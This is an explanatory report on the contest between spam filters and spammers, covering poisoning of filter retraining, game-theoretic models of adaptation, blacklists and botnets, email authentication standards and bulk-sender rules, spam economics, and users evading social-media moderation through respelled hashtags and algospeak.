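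A focused attack tries to block one specific message. A company bidding for a contract could send the customer spam containing the names of a rival's products and staff, so that the customer's filter learns to block the rival's bid. An attacker who knew most of the words in the target message kept it out of the inbox 90% of the time. Knowing 30% of the words was enough to change the label of 60% of the targets. These attacks used 300 messages against a mailbox of 5,000, which is 6%, although the paper gives it as 16%. Either figure is well above the 1% that the dictionary attack needed.

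The researchers tested two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact, measures each message's effect on the filter before using it for training. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the suspect message, and compares the results on 50 others. It does this five times and discards the message if it harms the filter too much.

Each dictionary message made the small filter misclassify at least 6.8 more legitimate messages on average, while each ordinary spam message added at most 4.4 such errors. A cut-off between those two numbers caught every dictionary message and discarded no ordinary spam. But one giant message has an unusually large effect on a filter trained on only 20 others, and an attacker could try spreading the dictionary over many smaller messages. The defence also failed to detect focused attacks. These target a message that hasn't arrived yet, so testing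 on old mail may not reveal the damage.

The second defence moves the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so a higher cut-off might still separate them. Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on half of the mail and used its scores on the other half to choose new thresholds. With these, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, and labelled only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it labelled almost all of the spam "unsure" too, even when the attack made up just 1% of the mail. Users would have to look through nearly all their spam to find the legitimate messages labelled "unsure".

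Attackers can also corrupt retraining gradually. Li and Vorobeychik describe an attack by Kloft and Laskov on systems that flag anything too far from the average of past data. Each planted item moves the average too little for anyone to notice, but the shifts add up to a large one over many rounds of retraining. Using large groups to label data, such as Hotmail's volunteers, also exposes a system to attack, because some of the labellers may be spammers.

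### Unreported spam, false alarms and forgotten attacks

Retraining can also go wrong without poisoning, because a filter can learn only from the misses that someone finds, and even careful users overlook many. Cormack and Lynam studied eight months of mail from a man who had been correcting his copy of SpamAssassin throughout. When they later had him recheck every message where one of their filters disagreed with his records, he found about 425 spam messages that both he and SpamAssassin had missed. SpamAssassin had recorded them as legitimate in the database it learned from.

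The same check turned up eight legitimate messages that he had never retrieved from his spam. People see the spam that reaches their inbox, but Nelson and colleagues note that a typical user rarely or never opens the spam folder. A filter's owner who relies on complaints will therefore collect new examples of spam much faster than new examples of legitimate mail.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack tested replacing the spam in a filter's training set with newer spam while keeping the old legitimate mail. In the first of their two mailboxes, the filter missed almost no spam, but false alarms rose sharply because it had learned to recognize new messages instead of spam. This happened even when the legitimate mail in the training set was only a month or two old.

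To find out how, they trained the same filter to tell new mail from old. It relied on small details in the headers, such as the names of mail servers and whether the clocks were on summer time. Removing only the dates didn't help. After they removed the other details too, training on new spam and old legitimate mail worked better than training on old mail of both kinds. In the second mailbox, however, adding only new spam still increased false alarms even without these details.

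A filter can also lose its ability to catch old attacks. Some owners discard old training mail to save space and keep up with change, and Bogofilter, another free spam filter, deletes words that haven't appeared for some time. SpamAssassin's developers seem to have done something similar when they dropped rules for a kind of spam that had become rare. By 2010, that kind of spam was growing slightly again.

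A neural filter can forget old examples even if nobody deletes them, because training on new examples changes the weights it used to classify the old ones. In a small experiment in *Introducing Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training (ACAT) to Enhance ML Robustness*, elShehaby, Kotha and Matrawy (2024) retrained a neural spam filter three times on messages in which a program had swapped words for similar ones. The filter's accuracy on a test set that included such messages rose from 70% to 96%. Its accuracy on the original training mail fell from 99.55% to as low as 97.81%, at which point it made almost five times as many errors on that mail as before.

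They avoided that loss by penalizing changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier mail, but with this penalty, accuracy on the attacked test set reached only 88%. All three rounds used the same kind of attack, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on a new attack makes a filter worse at catching an older one.

Keeping every old example would reduce forgetting, and Li and Vorobeychik's guarantee holds only if owners keep the generated ones. But Martins da Cruz and Cormack warn that a filter that keeps adding training mail and never drops any may eventually fit the quirks of that mail too closely.

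## Do game models predict that the contest settles down?

Once spammers know about the aware filter, they can stop disguising their mail, and the owner can go back to the plain filter. A small game with invented payoffs shows why this switching might never end. The spammer sends either the ordinary pitch or a version disguised with good words. The owner runs plain naive Bayes, which catches only the ordinary pitch, or the aware filter, which catches only the disguised one. The spammer gains 5 if a message gets through and loses 1 for disguising it. The owner loses 4 if the filter misses a message and loses 1 for running the aware filter.

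| | Plain filter | Aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pitch | Spammer 0, owner 0 | Spammer 5, owner −5 |
| Disguised pitch | Spammer 4, owner −4 | Spammer −1, owner −1 |

In every box, one player would do better by switching. If the owner runs the plain filter, the spammer disguises the pitch. The owner then switches to the aware filter, the spammer drops the disguise, and the owner goes back to the plain filter.

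The game has a Nash equilibrium only if both players choose at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. Let q be the chance that the owner runs the plain filter. The ordinary pitch earns the spammer 5(1 − q) on average and the disguised one earns 5q − 1, so the two are equal when q is 0.6. The spammer would always use the disguise if q were higher and never use it if q were lower. Let p be the chance that the spammer uses the disguise. The owner loses 4p on average with the plain filter and 5 − 4p with the aware one, so the two are equal when p is 0.625.

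At this equilibrium the spammer earns 2 per message, the owner loses 2.5, and 52.5% of the spam gets through. Both sides keep changing what they do, so the contest has settled only in the sense that the proportions stay the same.

If a disguise costs 3 instead of 1, the spammer's earnings halve, but the owner still loses 2.5. This is because the spammer's mix has to keep the owner indifferent between the two filters, so it depends only on the owner's costs. If a disguise costs more than 5, the spammer stops using disguises, and the plain filter catches all the spam.

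### Who moves first

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player sees the other's choice in advance. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other replies knowing that choice. The same payoffs give very different results under these two setups.

| What the players know | What the spammer sends | Owner's average |
|---|---|---|
| The spammer sees which filter the owner has chosen | Disguised pitch | −4 |
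| Neither sees the other's choice | A random mix | −2.5 |
| The spammer knows how often the owner runs each filter, but not which is running | Ordinary pitch | About −2 |
| The owner sees which pitch the spammer has chosen | Ordinary pitch | 0 |

In the third case, the owner announces that the plain filter will run slightly less than 60% of the time. The ordinary pitch is then slightly more profitable for the spammer, and the plain filter, which catches it, still runs more often than the other. The owner does better by announcing the odds than by keeping them secret. That holds only if the spammer can't find out which filter is running, and at Hotmail spammers could check by opening an account.

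### Prediction games

Real filter owners set weights for thousands of words rather than choosing between two filters. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, looked for conditions under which a game of this size has exactly one Nash equilibrium. In their proof, they showed that two matrices each had a certain property, but wrongly assumed that their sum must have it too. The mathematician Christian Kanzow found the mistake and corrected it with them in Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*.

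In their game, the filter's owner chooses the word weights w while the senders, whom the model treats as one player, choose how to alter their messages. Each side tries to keep its own cost low:

filter's cost = average penalty for errors on the altered messages + (ρ_f / 2) · ‖w‖²

senders' cost = average penalty for looking like spam + (ρ_s / 2) · average squared change to a message

‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so ρ_f sets how strongly the owner avoids large weights. ρ_s sets the size of the penalty senders face for changing their messages.

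At least one equilibrium exists if these costs are smooth and bowl-shaped and neither side can make unlimited changes. For logistic regression with every message counting equally, there is exactly one if

ρ_f · ρ_s ≥ 1

If senders can change messages easily, the owner has to keep the weights small. With ρ_s at 0.1, for example, ρ_f must be at least 10. The general theorem also requires the two sides' penalties to curve in the same way, which Brückner and colleagues call a crucial restriction.

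Uniqueness matters because the players choose separately. If there were two equilibria and each player aimed for a different one, both could do arbitrarily badly.

One of their two methods finds the equilibrium like this:

1. Start from a guess at the weights and the altered messages.
2. Work out each side's best reply to the other's current choice.
3. Move both sides part of the way towards those replies, by an amount that reduces what they could still gain by switching.
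4. Repeat until the choices stop changing.

In the repeated version of the 2004 game, each side switched fully to its best reply every time, and the results kept oscillating.

When ρ_f · ρ_s met the condition, repeated runs from different starting points always reached the same equilibrium. They still did when ρ_f · ρ_s was a quarter of the required value. At an eighth or a sixteenth of that value, some runs reached different equilibria or never settled.

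### How the equilibrium filter did on later mail

Brückner and colleagues then trained filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest part of a mail collection and tested them on later mail from 20 successive periods. They did this with four collections, which gave 80 comparisons between any two filters. The equilibrium version of logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary version in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. For the support vector machine, another way of fitting word weights, the equilibrium version did significantly better in 65 and significantly worse in 2.

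Both equilibrium filters also beat a filter trained for the worst case, in which a spammer deletes whichever 25 words hurt the filter most. Spammers want sales, and the deletions that hurt a filter most aren't always the most profitable.

The researchers found no significant gain on one collection, TREC 2007, which covers only a few months. They think its early and late mail were nearly identical. The advantage also shrank as the training set grew, and finding the equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

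Preparing a filter for an attack also makes it perform worse if none comes. On mail from an email provider, ordinary logistic regression had an F1 score of 0.957 when nobody altered the messages and 0.912 when a simulated spammer played the equilibrium strategy. The equilibrium filter scored about 0.925 in both cases.

These results are good evidence that an equilibrium filter loses less accuracy over time than an ordinary one when neither is retrained. They are weaker evidence that spammers were playing the equilibrium, which the researchers didn't claim to know. A filter built to handle changes in senders' wording may do better simply because it depends less on any one word. The tests also don't compare the equilibrium filter with one whose owner keeps retraining it on fresh labels, as Hotmail did.

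### Letting the spammer see the filter

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) warned that a filter's owner may be unwise to play the Nash equilibrium if spammers can probe the filter, act irrationally, or have more than one equilibrium to choose from. They therefore modeled a game in which the owner commits to a filter first and the spammer responds to it.

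The owner now has to solve one optimization problem inside another, because judging a filter requires working out the spammer's best reply to it. Such problems are NP-hard even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer made theirs manageable by assuming that senders can change features by any amount. The best reply then changes each feature in proportion to the filter's weight on it, which reduces the two problems to one that standard software can work on, though it may find only a locally best answer. But a word is either in a message or not, so the calculated reply may be one that no spammer could send.

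### Where the contest might end

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, asked how well a classifier would do once neither side had a reason to change. One of their examples is a detector that flags a computer as a malware-controlled spam sender if it sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The attacker sends fewer, and the defender lowers the limit. Eventually a lower limit would flag too many ordinary users, and sending even less spam would no longer be profitable.

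In their model, the adversary moves first. It chooses the change that leaves it the most profit once the best classifier against that change is in place, and this choice is the end state. Larger changes reduce the profit from each item that gets through.

They compared three features, each used alone. The table shows the gap between the average good and bad item, the payoff lost by changing the feature by one unit (on a scale where an unaltered item that gets through earns 1), and the error rates. The starting error rates follow from the distributions they chose.

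| Feature | Gap between classes | Cost of change | Error at the start | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| B | 2.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| C | 3 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

Feature C separates the classes best at first but worst at the end, because attackers can change it without effort. Feature A is the hardest to change, but B still ends up ahead of it because B started out better and is hard enough to change that it keeps most of its lead.

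How hard a feature is to change can matter even less than this. In another simulation, with five features, the easiest one to change was the best single feature at the end, because bad items already varied so much on it that altering them gained the adversary little. The error of a detector using only the hardest feature to change rose from 5% to 30%, which is no better than letting everything through, since 30% of the items were bad. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues used an approximate method to calculate these figures.

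Brückner and Scheffer object to models in which the adversary moves first, because the owner then only has to fit a classifier to a change the adversary has already revealed. This order was the best one for the owner in the small game above. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues defend having the adversary move first as a fair description of how owners adjust a classifier after seeing an attack. But real owners need time to find and label what the classifier missed, so these end-state error rates are probably too low.

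### Why thresholds become random

Dritsoula and colleagues let the owner use any classification rule. The attacker gets a reward that depends on the attack and a fixed penalty if caught, while the owner is penalized for false alarms. In their numerical example, an attacker can hit a target up to 100 times. Each hit is worth 1, the penalty for getting caught is 120, and normal users average 20 hits.

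If the owner flags anyone with 30 hits or more, attackers stop at 29, and the owner then has a reason to lower the threshold to 29. No fixed threshold is stable, so at equilibrium the owner draws one at random from a range that extends to the largest attack. Nearly every threshold in that range has a probability of 1/120. One more hit then earns the attacker 1 but raises the chance of getting caught by 1/120, which reduces the expected payoff by 120 × 1/120 = 1. Every attack in the range therefore has the same expected payoff.

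More generally, if the possible rewards in order are r_1, r_2 and so on,

P(threshold = r_i) = (r_i − r_(i−1)) / cost of getting caught

for thresholds inside the range. If the owner used one of them less often than this, attackers would all move just past it.

The attackers randomize too. Over most of the range, they choose each number of hits with probability proportional to how often normal users make that many. This keeps the owner indifferent, because the extra false alarms would exactly cancel the benefit of catching more attackers at any point.

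Dritsoula and colleagues say their model doesn't fit ordinary spam filtering, because a spammer earns nothing from a blocked message. It fits malware in an app store better, since the app may make money before the store removes it. A store might also struggle to justify a random threshold to honest developers, because two who behaved identically could get different results.

### When everyone adapts

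In the spam models, honest senders barely change their behaviour, but when classifiers decide on loans or university places, honest people adjust too. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2016) studied a Stackelberg game in which an institution publishes its classifier and each applicant then decides whether to spend money or effort altering their features.

Suppose a university wants students whose true score is at least 60, and any applicant can gain up to 10 points from coaching that teaches nothing useful. If the coaching costs less than a place is worth, the university should set its threshold at 70. Everyone with a true score of 60 or more can reach it, and nobody else can. The classifier makes no errors, but applicants with true scores between 60 and 70 have to pay for coaching. If coaching can actually add 15 points, a threshold of 70 admits everyone with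 a true score of 55 or more.

Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal classifier for cases like this, where the cost of a change depends on one score for the applicant's starting point and another for their end point. For costs in general, even approximating the optimal classifier is NP-hard.

The university in this example anticipates the response. Most filter owners just retrain on whatever arrives. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when that is enough. They call a model stable if it is the best one for the data that appears when it is in use. Retraining always reaches a single stable model if

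ε < γ / β

Here ε is how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the training penalty rises as the model moves away from its best setting, and β limits how fast the slope of that penalty can change. People's responses to the model have to be weak compared with how strongly training on the data pushes the model toward its best setting.

A filter might treat the word "meeting" as a sign of legitimate mail. The more weight it gives the word, the more spammers use it, and the lower the word's weight after retraining. If each new weight is 2 − ε times the old one, starting from 2, then γ/β is 1.

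- If ε is 0.5, the weight goes 2, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and settles at 1.33.
- If ε is 1, it goes 2, 0, 2, 0 forever.
- If ε is 1.5, it goes 2, −1, 3.5, −3.25, with bigger swings each time.

An owner can stop these swings by penalizing large weights. If the penalty halves each new weight, the process settles even when ε is 1.5. Brückner and colleagues' condition means roughly the same thing, that the owner has to be more cautious the more easily senders can respond. The drawback is that the filter makes less use of informative words.

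A stable model isn't necessarily a good one, since another model might do better once people respond to it. The condition also requires that small changes in the filter cause only small changes in the mail. A single spammer may alter a million messages at once when a disguise becomes worthwhile, but the response would be smoother if the mail came from many spammers with different costs.

### Unknown costs and many spammers

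Using any of these games requires knowing what the attacker gains and the penalty for each change. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the senders' penalty for changing their mail, ρ_s, from the newest mail available for training. The value of ρ_s had almost no effect on the filter's performance on that mail, but a much larger effect on later mail. They concluded that ρ_s was hard to estimate without labelled future mail or other knowledge of the senders, and used fixed values instead.

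Treating all attackers as one player can also change the prediction. Suppose half of the spam in the small game comes from people for whom a disguise costs 6, perhaps because they use old software. They never disguise anything, so at most half of the spam is disguised, which is below the 62.5% at which the aware filter becomes worth running. The owner therefore always runs the plain filter, the skilled spammers always use disguises, and nobody has a reason to change. Adding less skilled spammers makes the contest settle, with the filter catching all of their spam and none of the rest. Dritsoula and colleagues say that their game would differ significantly with more than one type of strategic attacker.

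An equilibrium also covers only the moves that the model includes. A model in which spammers can only change words leaves out putting the sales pitch in an image, which spammers were doing by 2006. The filter's owner can also change the game. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues recommend finding new features, or making existing ones harder to change, when no combination of features gives an acceptable error rate at equilibrium.

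### Planning for an unknown attacker

Adversarial risk analysis, which Naveiro and colleagues used for spam in 2018, replaces these unknowns with probability distributions. The owner works out what the attacker would do in each case and chooses the best response to the resulting distribution of attacks.

In the small game, a spammer who expects the plain filter with probability b will use a disguise if it costs less than 10b − 5. Suppose the owner thinks b is 0.9, and so expects the spammer to use a disguise if it costs less than 4. If the owner considers any cost from 0 to 5 equally likely, the chance of a disguise is 80%, and the aware filter is better. If the range is 0 to 8, the chance is 50%, and the plain filter is better.

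This method deals with unknown costs, and it can include several kinds of spammer by giving each a probability. But the filter's owner has to guess what spammers believe about the filter, and a bad guess can lead to the wrong choice. The method also can't assign a probability to a trick that nobody has thought of. It doesn't predict that the contest will end, because it only helps one player choose what to do next.

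### Which predictions fit the spam record?

In all of these models, the outcome depends on what attackers can change and what they lose by changing it, so a classifier's accuracy on unaltered data is a poor guide to how well it will work later. The models differ on what a settled contest would look like. In Brückner and colleagues' game and in performative prediction, the owner can eventually stop changing the filter if attackers respond weakly enough. In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, the owner has to keep changing the threshold at random, with fixed probabilities.

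The spam record fits a steady mix of tactics better than a filter that never needs changing. In the TREC evaluations, the overall difficulty of filtering spam seemed to have levelled off, but filters without recent training mail soon fell behind. An endless cycle of tactics, or spammers advertising new products, could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that either side was playing an equilibrium strategy.

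## What has held spam down besides reading the message?

Spammers can easily change a word, so a filter that reads only the text needs constant retraining. Mail providers therefore also judge messages by things that are harder to change, such as the computer that sent them and the past behaviour of the sending domain. Others have tried to reduce spammers' profits by making sending more expensive or cutting off payments.

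### Blacklists and botnets

A spammer can write any name in a message's "From" line. The IP address, the number that identifies the sending computer on the internet, is much harder to fake because the receiving server has to reply to it during delivery. Mail providers give each IP address a reputation based on how much spam comes from it, and several groups share blacklists of bad addresses.

In 2007 most blacklists updated once an hour. Some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one IP address before the next update, then switched to another. Blacklists also wrongly flagged honest senders who inherited a spammer's old address or shared one with a spammer.

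By 2007 many spammers were using botnets, networks of ordinary people's computers that one operator controls through malicious software. Each newly infected computer has an address with no history of spam. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) say in *Spamalytics* that blacklists drove the creation of large botnets. Specialists infected the computers and rented them to spammers, in one case for $3 a month per computer.

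Blacklists added these computers quickly. Kanich and colleagues infiltrated a botnet called Storm and compared 40,864 of its machines with a blacklist that held 4 to 6 million addresses at any time. The blacklist included 81% of the machines at some point. Most of those were already on it when the researchers first saw them receive orders to send spam, and the rest typically appeared within an hour and a half. Of the machines that never appeared on it, more than three quarters never reported delivering a message.

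Delivery rates fell at most domains after a machine was on the list, though filters may also have been learning to recognize the campaign by then. Many small domains seemed to have no effective defence against spam.

Botnets also depend on the servers that send commands to the infected machines. In November 2008, internet providers disconnected McColo, a California company that hosted these servers for several large botnets. By most estimates, spam worldwide fell by at least half almost overnight, then took about four months to return to its earlier level. The machines were still infected, so the operators mainly needed a new host for their servers.

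### Proving which domain sent a message

Three standards now let a receiving server check the domain in the "From" line. They all use records that the domain's owner publishes in the internet's public directory of domain names. Yahoo's *FAQs* and Cloudflare (2026) describe them in similar terms:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lists the IP addresses that may send mail for the domain.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature to each message, which shows that the domain signed it and that nobody has altered it since.
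- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) sets out what should happen to a message that fails both checks. The owner can ask for no action, for delivery to the spam folder, or for rejection.

DMARC also requires the domain that passes SPF or DKIM to match the one in the "From" line. Otherwise a spammer could pass SPF with their own domain while showing the reader a bank's address.

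None of this stops spammers from authenticating domains they own. When SenderID, a standard similar to SPF, came out in 2004, spammers used it more than legitimate senders did. They registered new domains and published correct records for them.

Authentication still helps because it ties a reputation to whoever controls the domain. Suppose a shop has sent mail that people want for years. Authentication lets a filter trust mail sent in the shop's name and blame the shop for any spam. Without authentication, the filter can't safely do either, because any spammer could be using the name. HackerNoon's *Sendmarc Releases DMARCbis Fireside Chat Featuring Co-Editor Todd Herr* (2026) makes the same point, and adds that authentication doesn't replace good sending practices.

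A spammer can replace a domain that has a bad reputation, but the new domain needs time to build a good reputation. Yahoo warns that a sudden spike in mail can make a sender look compromised, so a spammer can't simply register a domain and send millions of messages the next day. It is often easier to break into an account that already has a good reputation.

### The rules for bulk senders

For years, mail providers couldn't reject all unauthenticated mail, because too many honest senders hadn't set up authentication records. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced that Google would require these records from February 2024 for anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. These senders would also have to let people unsubscribe from commercial mail with one click, process unsubscribe requests within two days, and keep spam complaints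 below a set rate. Yahoo introduced similar rules but doesn't publish the volume at which they apply.

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* requires bulk senders to use both SPF and DKIM and to publish a DMARC record, although the record can specify no action. Google calculates each sender's complaint rate daily and wants it below 0.1%. The rate should never reach 0.3%, about one complaint per 333 messages. Yahoo's upper limit was also 0.3% when Palisade, an email company, checked in July 2026.

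Google enforced the rules gradually at first and has been getting stricter since November 2025. Gmail now temporarily or permanently rejects mail that fails authentication, or puts it in the spam folder. A bulk sender with a complaint rate above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that, by Google's figures, Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages after the rules took effect, a drop of 265 billion in 2024. If both numbers refer to the same change, the total fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion.

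That is a large effect on authentication, but it doesn't measure spam, because a spammer who sets up SPF and DKIM also reduces the number of unauthenticated messages. AutoSPF's *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate* reports a 35% drop in holiday-season phishing, which is more relevant, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that the rules caused the drop. AutoSPF also reports that 63% of senders with a DMARC record were still asking for no action in 2025, which lets them see forgeries of their domain but doesn't ask anyone to block them.

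For one group of senders, Google is replacing the spam filter with checks on identity and complaints. Engadget's *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* describes a program, due to start on September 8, 2026, for US political committees that send from a verified domain and have less than 0.3% of their messages marked as spam. A committee that sends a million messages could have almost 3,000 marked as spam and still qualify.

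### What a million messages earned

Kanich and colleagues also measured how much money spam made. Storm's machines received their orders through other infected machines that acted as relays. The researchers ran eight relays and changed the links in the spam orders passing through them, so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the advertised websites. The copy of an online pharmacy showed an error message at checkout, and they counted each attempt to check out as a sale.

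| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server | About 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Sales | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages. With so few sales, chance alone could easily have put that figure anywhere between about $5 and $11.

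Whether this is enough depends on the cost of sending. Let d be the share of messages delivered, r the share of delivered messages that lead to a sale, m the profit on a sale before sending costs, and c the cost of sending one message. A spammer who sends N messages makes N · d · r sales, earns N · d · r · m, and pays N · c. N cancels out, so spam pays while

d · r · m > c

In the pharmacy campaign, d was 0.238, counting every message that a mail server accepted, and r was about 1 in 3 million. The average sale was $97.57. Spammers usually sold for a pharmacy on commission, and at 50% they would have kept about $49 per sale. The left side is then $3.93 per million messages. Kanich and colleagues put the usual price of hiring someone to send a million messages at just under $80, about 20 times what the spammers would have earned from them.

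Yet the spam kept coming, and the researchers think Storm's owners were sending it themselves, because it went to the same addresses as the messages they used to infect new machines. Their main expense would then have been the fixed cost of two or three good programmers. The eight relays handled about 1.5% of Storm, so the whole pharmacy campaign could have brought in about $3.5 million a year before the pharmacy took its share. The researchers warn against applying their results to other campaigns.

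The condition also explains how better filters can lead to more spam. If filters halve d, each message earns half as much, but the spammer can recover the lost revenue by sending twice as many. This works only while a message earns more than it costs to send.

### Cutting off the payments

Filters and blacklists reduce d. Defenders can also reduce m by making it harder for spammers to collect money. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories* (2011), looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, identified the sales programs that ran the sites selling medicines, copies of luxury goods and pirated software, and made more than 100 purchases.

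| What the sellers needed | How concentrated it was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had almost 40% of the domains | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web server | One company hosted just over 10% of the servers | A cheap infected machine, or hosting from $30 a month |
| Bank to accept card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the goods | Setup fees and days or weeks of checks |

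Shutting down spam domains achieves little unless it happens fast. At $3.93 in revenue per million messages, a $1 domain pays for itself after about 250,000 messages, which Storm's operators could send in minutes.

Banks were much harder to replace. The researchers couldn't find a payment company willing to provide a working account in less than five days. When they placed more orders over the next four months, many programs were still using the same banks. Others had switched, but only one new bank appeared.

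The 95% figure is extrapolated from only 76 purchases for which the researchers had bank details. They assumed that every site in a sales program used the same bank. That assumption held in nearly all of their orders, so the main finding is probably sound.

They proposed that US credit card issuers refuse certain payments to the banks on the list. A few test purchases could update the list faster than a seller could open a new account. They expected political difficulties, although issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments.

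Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) disputed reports that closing the three banks would end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Blocking card payments also wouldn't affect spam that promotes a cheap stock, since the spammer profits by selling shares after the price rises.

### Charging for each message

Spam would also become unprofitable if c, the cost of sending a message, were high enough. Researchers have proposed making senders spend computer time on each message, solve a puzzle that is easy for people but hard for computers, or make a tiny payment. On the 2008 figures, a payment of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have been enough.

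None of these schemes took hold for incoming mail. A provider can't reject mail that lacks a payment or a solved puzzle until most honest senders include one, and they have little reason to do so until providers require it. Outlook 2007 included computational puzzles, the first large deployment of the idea, but senders and providers still waited for each other to act.

Computational puzzles also burden honest senders more than they burden spammers with botnets. If each message took ten seconds of computing, a newsletter with a million subscribers would need one computer for 116 days. Levchenko and colleagues cite prices of $5 to $10 for a thousand infected machines in Asia. A spammer who bought one machine for a cent and used it for a day could send 8,640 messages, at a cost of $1.16 per million, so the pharmacy spam would still make money.

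Charging worked better for outgoing mail. Services such as Hotmail had to stop spammers from opening accounts to send spam, and the people who ran Hotmail's filters found economic measures surprisingly successful there. A provider controls its own accounts, so it can require a puzzle at sign-up and limit how much mail a new account can send without needing anyone else to adopt the scheme. If solving the puzzle costs a spammer one cent and the account can send 1,000 messages before the provider closes it, sending a million messages costs $10. An honest user solves the puzzle once and may never notice the limit.

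### Attackers with more to gain

All of these defences work best against spammers who earn very little per message. Suppose a fraudster poses as a company's boss and asks staff to transfer money, and one delivered message in 1,000 brings in $10,000. Each delivered message is then worth $10 on average. If a filter stops 99.9% of messages, as Google claims Gmail does with spam, phishing and malware, each one sent still earns a cent on average, which is 125 times the $80-per-million price.

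Such a fraudster earns enough to justify spending weeks building up a domain's reputation and paying for a language model. In the experiment described earlier, rewriting a message with a language model cost 0.17 cents, more than 200 times what the pharmacy campaign took in per message but only about a sixth of the cent the fraudster takes in. The fraudster also sends too few messages to count as a bulk sender or attract many complaints, and may take payment by bank transfer, which a block on card payments wouldn't stop.

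The break-even condition doesn't apply to people who send propaganda or abuse for a cause. They sell nothing, so there are no customer payments to cut off. Higher costs reduce how many messages they can afford to send, but they can keep sending at a loss as long as someone funds them.

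## How do social media users and organised abusers evade moderation?

Social media platforms run classifiers over posts, accounts and uploaded files, and people try to evade all of them. They can reword banned speech, open or steal another account after losing one, and edit copies of a video that the platform has already identified. Many of these people have nothing to sell, so the economic defences that work against spammers don't work against them.

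### Banned hashtags

In 2012, after press criticism, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr announced measures against posts that promote eating disorders. All three began showing a support message to anyone who searched for certain hashtags, the labels starting with # that let strangers find each other's posts. Instagram also blocked all results for some searches.

In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied how users responded to tag restrictions, using 2.5 million Instagram posts from 2011 to 2014. Users respelled the restricted tags, changing "thighgap" to "thyghgapp", for example, and the respellings grew more complex over time. Communities that used the variants had 15–30% higher participation and support, and their posts had more to do with self-harm.

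That doesn't prove the restrictions backfired. People who learn a respelled tag are probably the most committed members, so the variants may just have gathered them in one place.

A respelled tag also has the weakness that users have to know it before they can search for it, whereas someone reading a spam message only has to recognize a word like "m3ds". Once enough people know a variant for it to be useful, the platform's staff can find it too.

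Users can evade hashtag moderation by leaving out hashtags. For *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) found accounts by searching Instagram for usernames and profile descriptions, which the platform hadn't restricted, and by following topics on Tumblr. Only 779 of the 2,612 posts she collected had hashtags. Users recognized each other by the style of their pictures, abbreviations in their profiles and other signals that took her a long time to learn, whereas a paid moderator has a few seconds per post. Many profiles also carried a disclaimer such as "not pro-anything", and some named a back-up account in case the platform closed the main one.

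Gerrard had no comparison group, and many ordinary posts also have no hashtags, so the low share of tagged posts doesn't show by itself that people were avoiding moderation. The disclaimers and back-up accounts are better evidence.

She also found that the platforms themselves recommended the same material. When she followed the topic "bulimia", Tumblr showed her a support message and, beneath it, a promise of "all the best things about bulimia". Pinterest emailed her suggestions almost daily. She had posted nothing and followed no users. Blocking searches made little difference to people already in these communities, because recommendations brought the posts to them.

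### Algospeak

TikTok users alter individual words in captions and on-screen text, writing "seggs" for "sex" or "le$bean" for "lesbian", a practice known as algospeak. In June and July 2022, researchers interviewed 19 creators who used it, most of them in the United States. The creators tried to predict which words TikTok's software would flag, then changed those words while keeping them clear enough for their audience. They complained that moderation ignored context, seemed random and fell hardest on marginalized groups.

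The researchers chose people who already used algospeak and left out videos showing graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism. The interviews therefore show why people with harmless videos alter their words, but not what share of algospeak is harmless. The creators couldn't see whether altering a word had made any difference. TikTok evidently recognised some of the terms, because three of the 70 that the researchers looked up returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline.

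Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, concluded that algospeak helps creators avoid penalties but often makes their videos worse. News organizations face the same trade-off. Erika Marzano of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos on drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team now puts symbols and numbers into sensitive words and avoids substitute words, because these differ between languages and groups.

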